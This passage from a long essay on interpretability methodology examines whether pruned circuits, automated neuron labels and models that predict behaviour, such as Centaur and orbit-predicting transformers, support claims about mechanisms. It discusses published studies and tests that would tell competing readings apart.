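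The researcher also compared what individual nodes did before and after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, but in the original model it attended strongly to the name. In another circuit, a node's activation at the end of the sentence signalled the gender of the first name, but in the original model it did not depend on that name at all. A third node detected questions only after pruning. Pruning had created the behaviour that made these circuits look easy to interpret.

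These experiments did not follow Gao and colleagues' method exactly. The researcher set inactive nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. He or she later suspected that setting them to their average values would have been more faithful, but would have added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. One commenter had generally found that using averages gave smaller circuits than using zeros. The results are also about pruning, and don't establish whether training models with few connections is a good idea.

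### Making the ablation harder to exploit

Part of the trouble may come from layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most nodes leaves a smaller total, which this step scales up, so a few nodes with weak effects can determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the original model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

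A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* pointed out that someone who can switch off any set of nodes in a large network can get almost any result by choosing nodes whose effects cancel. As a more general remedy, the commenter proposed switching off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A circuit that worked only because everything else was off would then fail. The adversary should have to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a correct circuit.

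This would make it harder for pruning to create new roles for nodes. But it might not distinguish the two pronoun rules, because a circuit that follows the wrong rule can still give the right answer on opposite-gender prompts whatever the adversary does. To distinguish them, researchers need prompts on which the two rules give different answers.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Even a well-chosen set of prompts may cover several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when researchers treat such mechanisms as one. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits on addition, on recalling what a box contains after a description such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and on an even mixture of the two tasks. They kept 5% of the model's connections each time.

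| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task is almost useless on the other, but the circuit from the mixture (last row) does well on both. That circuit mostly combines the other two. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. A high score on every part of a benchmark therefore does not show that the model uses one mechanism for all of it.

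Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and tested circuits found on one variant with inputs from another. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
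| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

They counted a transfer as a failure whenever the circuit scored lower than one found on the new variant by more than sampling noise, so some failures may be small. Others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Transfer in only one direction may mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more. For example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but one found on sums of two did not work for sums of three.

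The number of connections two circuits share is a poor predictor of whether they will transfer. The typical overlap was 55% for pairs that transferred in one direction and 54% for pairs that transferred in both. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words shared few connections but still worked on each other's prompts.

Transfer can fail much more severely when researchers find a circuit on a single prompt. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the circuits found on two subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 shared only 13% of their combined connections. On one of the prompts, the full model favored the correct verb form by 12 percentage points, but the circuit from the other prompt favored the wrong form by 22 points.

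Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They estimated how much each connection mattered for each prompt, then grouped prompts with similar patterns. In the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random. The method can suggest where to look for separate mechanisms, but researchers still have to test whether they exist.

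### Circuits that survive changes to the data

Researchers also want to know whether a slightly different choice of examples would have given them a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, can answer this with a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the data set with probability d, and run the search on the rest.
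2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component only if there is strong statistical evidence that the search would choose it in more than a share t of such runs.

With 99.9% confidence, every component that they keep would still be in the circuit after any r changes to the data set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example. The number r is

r = log(1.5 − t) / log d, rounded down.

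For image recognition, they used d = 0.6 and t = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. For IOI, they used d = 0.95 and t = 0.90, which gives 9.96, so the guarantee covers nine changes to a set of 100 prompts.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. Suppose researchers applied the method to the pronoun task using only opposite-gender prompts, found a circuit that followed the wrong rule, and certified it as stable under up to nine changes to the prompt set. Adding nine same-gender prompts would then leave all its components in place, even though those are the prompts that reveal the mistake.

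The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of data, which Anani and colleagues tested separately. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool standard networks, their certified circuits scored 94% and ordinary circuits scored 60%, but the full network scored only 7%. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would have scored 100%. The score measures whether a circuit recognises its class, which may be useful, but a circuit that is so much more accurate than the full network is a poor account of that network.

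The language results have the same problem to a lesser degree. On 100 IOI prompts with added distractions, GPT-2 small was right on 79%, an ordinary circuit on 85% and a certified circuit on 91%, so the certified circuit was right on at least 12 prompts that the model got wrong. When the search was repeated on new kinds of images, the certified circuits generally changed less than the ordinary ones. This is better evidence for the method, because it shows that the method reduces the influence of the particular examples.

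### Checking where a circuit should have no effect

A circuit can also pass tests on new inputs because it is too general. If disabling it damages almost everything the model does, the target task will suffer however it is worded. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from whole components overlap heavily across unrelated tasks, because they contain mostly the same MLPs. Circuits built from individual neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

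*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proposes four "unit tests" for this, named after the small checks that programmers write for their code:

- The effect of an intervention should survive rewording that makes no difference to the task.
- It should disappear on closely matched prompts where the mechanism has nothing to do.
- The intervention should do little damage to other behaviour.
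- It should work better than cheap interventions of the same size.

For the S-inhibition heads, a matched prompt could be a sentence about three different people, with no repeated name to suppress. Stronger interventions usually have larger effects on both the target and everything else, so the paper also recommends plotting the two effects against each other at several strengths. The evidence so far comes from one controlled case and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact version of GPT-2. In the pilot, testing only the target task could miss failures that depended on particular words or on negation.

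### A circuit that transferred

Some circuits do hold up outside the template on which researchers found them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses between "is" and "are". It uses pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with the first noun, not the second. The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons strengthen the signal for singular or plural at the subject, the head carries it to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons turn it into a choice of verb.

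They measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form disappeared when they replaced the circuit's activations with averages. They also swapped in activations from the other sentence of the pair and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb form.

| Sentence type | Preference lost with averages | Shift after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase between subject and verb, as in the original template | 78% | 83% |
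| Relative clause about what the subject does | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause about what someone does to the subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

A circuit that relied on the preposition, or on a fixed distance between subject and verb, should have failed on most of these. Activations from one template could also control the verb in another, although those from the simplest sentences did so only weakly. Yao and colleagues also looked for a single direction in the head's output that carries the signal. Swapping that direction moved the preference by 71%, about as much as swapping the whole output (68%), and swapping everything except that direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore probably does not work by activating an otherwise unused path, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

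Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand. They do not claim that the circuit is complete, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal. When they added an adverb to the end of the phrase, just before the verb, the circuit no longer accounted for the model's choice.

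## Neuron explanations drawn from the strongest examples

Researchers test circuits on hundreds of prompts, but they often base explanations of single neurons on far fewer inputs. They collect the handful of inputs that activate a neuron most, look for what those inputs have in common, and name the neuron after it. For such a label, premise 4 is that these inputs represent everything the neuron responds to.

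According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron labelled "blue" should be active whenever the word "blue" appears, stay close to zero otherwise, and move the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes the neuron. A list of the examples that activate the neuron most strongly establishes none of this. Even if "blue" appears in every example on the list, the neuron may stay inactive when the word appears in most other sentences, and it may respond almost as strongly to many things unrelated to blue.

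### One neuron, three meanings

BERT can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the strongest examples among 164,246 questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

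The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets were the strongest examples for a neuron. Others were the strongest for a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and the rest were random sentences.

| Set of ten sentences | Both judges saw a pattern | Only one judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
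| Strongest for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely showed one. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding one is no evidence that a neuron has a distinct function. The patterns also changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets.

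Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each data set also occupies its own region, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each. But for about 2% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four data sets. A neuron can therefore carry a general signal that isn't apparent from the ten sentences that activate it most.

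### Checking a label in both directions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling for the roughly 300,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For each neuron, their method had four steps:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of text through the model and find the five that activate the neuron most.
2. Ask GPT-4 to describe what activates the neuron in them.
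3. Give GPT-4 only this description and have it predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The vast majority of labels scored poorly, as the researchers acknowledged in an announcement that AI Singapore reposted in 2024. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on how the neuron responded to them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later applied automated labelling to SAE features.

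A wrong label can still get a high score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". All five of its strongest excerpts contain "2000", so they fit the label. Only an excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) that at least one of the five random excerpts does.

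Huang and colleagues therefore tested labels in both directions. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8, and used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing words that each label covered. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average:

- **Precision** was 0.64, so 36% of the words that a label covered did not activate the neuron.
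- **Recall** was 0.50, so the label missed half of the words that did.

One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not to "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These labels did contain information, because labels paired with random neurons scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. That measure had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, but every label in the sample had already scored at least 0.8, so this doesn't show that GPT-4's score is useless. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as a response, whereas Bills and colleagues claimed only that high-scoring labels accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. But a reader who sees the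 label "days of the week" will probably expect the neuron to respond to every day, including Thursday.

The labels were less reliable as descriptions of how the neurons affect the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. For example, if a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those for 2000 while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's labels worked no better than random ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept worked much better, so the layers contained relevant neurons that the labels failed to identify. Changing a single neuron never had the predicted effect, but that is weak evidence against any one label, because hundreds of neurons may jointly represent a concept.

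### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known dispute about a neuron's label concerns neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, because it was active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation became superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron to help represent several.

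According to the online explainer *What are polysemantic neurons?*, researchers ruled out a shared feature using feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron. They required the images to differ from one another, and the results still looked like cats and cars. But these images are also examples of what activates the neuron most strongly, and making them differ does not remove a feature they all need to activate it that strongly.

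Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed such a feature on 15 October 2026 in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He looked again at the familiar grid of cat and car images for one thing they might all show, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

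The pool tables are good evidence that "cats and cars" was incomplete. They are weaker evidence against superposition, because someone who believed the neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture could add pool tables and trains to the list without explaining why they belong there. Cammarata similarly complains that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

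In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that cats and cars share the V shape. This revised claim is easier to defend than the claim that 4e:55 is simply a V-shape neuron, but it is harder to test, because a response to a cat fits the revised claim whether the V shape or the cat caused it.

### What the new audits counted

Working with modern AI tools, Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The 2023 project had found only 1.7% of the model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

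His other estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It counts poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, instead of whole neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the results from the essay:

| Judgement | Share of poles in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
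| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is important work, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. They come from different models and use different units and standards. The GPT-2 XL figures at least come from the same network. With 500 neurons, sampling error would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what the auditors counted as one meaning. The Qwen figures also depend on the thresholds the auditors chose.

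A control like the one for BERT would help. Auditors could receive the strongest examples for random directions, or sets that combine examples from two neurons without the auditors knowing, and judge how many have one main job. A rate of 90% for real neurons would be impressive if the rate for the combined sets were 10%, but would mean much less if it were 70%. We can't predict the rate from the BERT result, because its "neurons" were entries in a summary of the whole sentence, not units inside an MLP.

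Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do, which supports studying neurons directly. A circuit with only a few neurons is easier to examine, but each neuron's label could still be wrong.

### How loose "one meaning" can be

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. It is hard to define precisely what counts as one meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The unit has one meaning if the categories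 are mammals and other animals, but two if the categories are species.

Testing a label only on a neuron's strongest examples also raises the problem of flexibility, because a broader label can never do worse. Suppose a neuron's ten strongest images show four cats, four cars, a pool table and a train. "Cats" covers four of them, "cats and cars" covers eight, and "V shapes" covers all ten, but so does "objects".

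Broad labels are more likely to fail when researchers also check precision, which is how often the neuron responds to things the label covers. "Objects" predicts a response to spoons and lamps, so it would fail quickly. "V shapes" predicts a response to open scissors and paper planes, and could fail too. A narrow label produces fewer false positives but misses more of what activates the neuron. Covering many strong examples should count in a label's favor only if the neuron also responds to most of the other things the label covers.

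Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* shows how easily people can find a common theme. It imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then suggests that Italy produces them all. This explanation might be right, but Italy produces so many things that the same explanation would fit many random lists. The researcher would need to check that the neuron responds to Italian tiles and not to Spanish ones.

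The phrase "one main job, often with small related offshoots" also makes a label harder to refute, because an example that doesn't fit can count as an offshoot. Cammarata theorises that offshoots come from what he calls recursive generalisation. In his example, a neuron that began as a detector of the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a few such steps can connect almost any two ideas.

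Methods designed to find several meanings in a neuron tend to find them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to divide a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions, then groups similar ones. It found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This need not contradict Cammarata's result, since the five groups could be variants of one idea, and the number of meanings depends partly on how finely the researcher divides them.

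The essay contains an answer to this kind of objection. Cammarata argues that a neuron that means two or three things is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he goes further and calls monosemanticity, or having a single meaning, "almost the wrong question". He would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

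That is a better question, and it is close to the one Huang and colleagues asked, because a list of a neuron's strongest examples omits the inputs the neuron does not respond to. The appeal to similarity within the network is less convincing unless someone measures that similarity without using the disputed neuron. Otherwise, the evidence that two inputs are similar is just that they activate the same neuron.

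Cammarata's best example is a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes text as unrelated-looking characters. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of things. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. The label "pr" could easily have failed this check, because nobody could have seen the letters in the encoded strings.

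Nanda also doubts that even correct labels for individual neurons would give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when combined with a neuron for socks, so researchers have to explain how neurons work together.

### Tests that would separate the readings

To learn whether 4e:55 responds to V shapes or to cats and cars, researchers need images in which the two come apart:

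| Image | Response if it detects cats and cars | Response if it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car with a V shape | Strong | Strong |
| Cat or car with the V shape rounded off | Strong | Weak |
| Another object with a V shape | Weak | Strong |
| Another object without one | Weak | Weak |

The strongest examples mostly belong in the first row, where the readings agree. Pool tables and bullet trains belong in the third row and favour the V-shape reading, but they were found because the neuron responds to them. A fairer test would select V-shaped objects before checking the neuron's activations, then report how many failed to activate it. The revised reading, that the neuron detects cats and cars through their V shape, would need to specify how strongly the neuron should respond in the second and third rows before either result could count against that reading.

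Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with living brains. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, Binxu Wang warns that the name "cat neuron" may mislead, because people choose the test images and may leave out what the neuron responds to most. She and Carlos Ponce instead used the neurons' responses to guide an image generator. For 4e:55, researchers would also want generated images that keep the V shape and remove everything else about the cat.

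For language models, *DUNE* (2026) uses an "intruder" test that needs no label. A language model receives four passages that activate a neuron and one that does not belong, and has to pick out the odd one. A clever label therefore can't raise the score of a neuron whose examples have nothing in common, but the score still depends on which four passages the researchers choose.

Recursive generalisation also predicts the order in which a neuron acquires its responses. If "do it yourself" is an offshoot of "diy", versions of the model saved during training should show the neuron responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to the full phrase. Superposition gives no reason to expect that order. If a neuron began responding to cats and cars at the same time, through separate connections, it would be hard to describe those responses as branches of one idea.

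Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper with more detail on the audits, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. The Head Topics article, written after the 30 October revision, mentions no test of these predictions.

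## From predicting behaviour to claiming a mechanism

Psychologists can rarely intervene on what happens inside a person's mind, so they judge their theories mainly by how well those theories predict behaviour. A model trained on enough data can now predict behaviour very well without anyone proposing a theory first. Two such models, one of people's choices and one of planets' orbits, have led to disputes about what their accuracy proves.

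### Predicting the choices of 60,000 people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out the data from 160 experiments as text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives one participant's instructions, followed by everything that participant saw and chose. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

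Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58 (56%). Cognitive models, the equations that psychologists had devised for particular kinds of experiment, scored 0.56 (57%) and predicted choices less accurately than Centaur in all but one experiment.

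The researchers then altered the experiments, including the two-step task, in which participants choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. The training data included this version but not one with the same structure about magic carpets.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
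|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story in the two-step task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a task with uncertain rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning as a subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's training data included reward tasks with two options and with more than three, so a task with three was not far from that data. The cognitive model in that row used parameters from a single two-option task and did little better than guessing among three options (ln 3, or 1.10). The largest gap in the table is therefore partly due to the cognitive model's poor performance.

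### The case for Centaur

A model that sees a person's choices so far can score well by assuming the person will carry on as before. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play three games by itself, so that the earlier choices it saw were its own. In a game about exploring two options, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8. In the two-step task, its simulated players varied much as people do. Some repeated whatever had just brought a reward, some planned ahead using what they knew about the ships, and others mixed the two. In the third game, players had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the agent, and human participants had shown a similar difference.

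They also compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression that predicts brain activity from the activations, then tested it on a held-out part of the scanning session. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. With scans of five people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation averaged only 0.007 and was not significant at any single layer.

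Better predictions of brain activity need not mean that Centaur works more like a brain. Its predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and the participants pressed buttons with their right hand. Binz and colleagues themselves suggest this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that the whole comparison measures what any system must represent to do the task, whatever its mechanism. Avitan and Golan's simulations with vision models show that a flexible fitted map can make the wrong model predict best.

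### Using a predictor to find a theory

Binz and colleagues leave a unified theory of cognition to future research but give an example of how Centaur could contribute to one. In their example experiment, four experts of different reliability rate two products, and participants pick a product. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted better than three earlier ones, but much worse than Centaur.

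The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. This reduced the score on a measure of misfit that penalises free parameters from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5.

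The accurate predictor was put to good use here, because it showed exactly where a theory was failing. But the researchers conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. That does not follow, because every mixture of the two strategies is also a weighted sum of the ratings. Counting gives all four experts a weight of 1. The formula for following the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so an equal mixture gives them 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The weighted-sum strategy that did worse was only one version, with weights fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

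The better fit is evidence that people's weights differ from those four numbers, perhaps by different amounts for different people. It cannot show whether someone mixes two strategies or just trusts some experts more than others, because both accounts give the same probability for every choice. Premise 3 therefore fails however many choices the researchers collect.

### Whether prediction leads to explanation

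Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur would be no closer to a theory of cognition even if its predictions were perfect. A theory in their sense states which mental processes produce the behaviour, and Centaur does not specify any. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman's point that two theories can make the same predictions and still give researchers different ideas about what to try next. In their view, Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, which is a different goal.

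Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur could learn behaviour that no human shows. Serious theories of memory rule out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling things more easily as time passes. If the training data had contained such patterns, Centaur would probably have learned them too. Orr and colleagues cite tests of such cases by Bowers and colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). Roberts and Pashler made the same objection to flexible theories, and it explains the title *Not Even Wrong*. If Centaur had predicted badly, nobody could have known whether the training data, the fine-tuning or the transformer design was at fault, and no theory of the mind would have been refuted.

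Their argument from the number of parameters is weaker. Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, but fine-tuning adjusted only about 105 million of them, or about ten per choice, and testing on new participants guards against memorisation. Centaur can also help psychologists find gaps in their own theories. If it predicts choices that a cognitive model misses, the cognitive model has left out a regularity in people's behaviour, although that regularity may have little to do with how they think about the task.

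### Taking away the instructions

To see what Centaur relies on, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. They tried three changes:

- **No instructions:** the transcript kept only what the participant saw, chose and received.
- **Choices only:** it kept nothing but the letters of the keys the participant had pressed.
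- **Wrong instructions:** it began with a command to choose J every time, whatever else the text said.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with wrong ones. It beat them on two tasks when given only the letters. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original transcripts in every comparison, so it does make some use of the removed text. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

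Two of the three changes are weak evidence for this. In one task, people decide whether to plant trees in a garden. Even without instructions, the transcript includes how leafy each tree was, which key the participant pressed and how many points that earned, so a careful reader could work out the task. Responses to the command to choose J are also hard to interpret. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the command to answer J every time. But Centaur was trained to predict people, and the person in the transcript kept pressing other keys, so a good predictor should give more weight to those choices than to the command.

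The result with letters alone is more damaging. The letters contain nothing about trees or points, so Centaur could not have been modelling how the participant weighed them. It probably used the participant's habits, such as repeating the last choice or alternating. If habits are enough to beat the cognitive models on two tasks, a model can win the comparison without any account of how people learn or decide.

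Centaur also had an advantage in the original comparison because it could adapt to each participant from the earlier choices in the transcript, while the cognitive models used the same parameter values for everyone. When Binz and colleagues withheld the earlier choices for two other experiments, Centaur only matched the cognitive models. Much of its lead in those experiments therefore came from the record of earlier choices.

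### Models that knew where the treasure was

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether other language models could predict people equally well without Centaur's training. They gave five models a description of the two-step task and a file about its rewards. Each model made 300 decisions, which the researchers compared with a human participant's. They asked for each decision 150 times and treated the share of answers that matched the human choice as the probability the model gave that choice, so 90 matches counted as 60%.

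| Model | Score in the two-step task (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 |

The file, however, listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, and the models were instructed to base their choices on this information. Real participants found out only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the information, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing. The scores for Centaur and the cognitive model also come from a different and much larger set of choices, and Centaur's probabilities came directly from the model instead of from repeated answers. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is approximate. It does not show that ordinary language models predict people as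 well as Centaur does under the same conditions.

It is more useful as a control test. People don't know in advance where the treasure is, so an account of human choice that assumes they do is wrong. Yet the models with this knowledge appeared to fit better than the cognitive model, presumably because people learn which aliens are generous and so often pick one that has treasure. A score of about 0.55 on this task is therefore poor evidence that a model chooses the way people do.

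Da Pelo and colleagues also had three of the models write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at every decision. These levels correlated with human scans at up to 0.93, compared with a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur, but the two numbers measure different things. The models had received an example of typical activity across the regions and could have achieved a high correlation by repeating it every time. Centaur's score depended on predicting how activity within a region changed during the task. The experiment shows that one kind of correlation with brain data can arise easily, but it does not refute the comparison with Llama.

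The LAPITHS framework also rates how plausible a model is as an account of cognition. Centaur received 0.42 out of 1, partly because its weights stay fixed during the task and its design has no explicit step for planning which planet to visit. Both reasons concern only the model's design. A transformer might still track rewards and plan ahead in its activations, and finding out would require experiments on those activations.

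### Accurate orbits without forces

We can't check Centaur against a complete account of how people make choices, because nobody has one. Physicists do, however, know the law that governs planetary orbits. Isaac Newton explained Kepler's ellipses by a gravitational force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

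They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the planets' positions. High values are easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Predicting that a planet stays where it was gives 99.8% less squared error than always guessing its average position. But the transformer's error was only about one six-thousandth of that rule's error one step ahead, and one thousandth 100 steps ahead.

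Even perfect predictions would not have shown that the transformer had learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulation, so every orbit was an ellipse. Kepler's description fitted the data as well as Newton's, and adding more orbits from the same simulation could not have distinguished the two.

### The inductive-bias probe

To separate the two, Vafa and colleagues examined what the transformer learned from a small amount of new data. A few examples don't determine what to predict in other cases, so every learner has to favour some ways of extending them over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A transformer that represents orbits in Newton's terms should easily learn other quantities that depend on the Newtonian state, which consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

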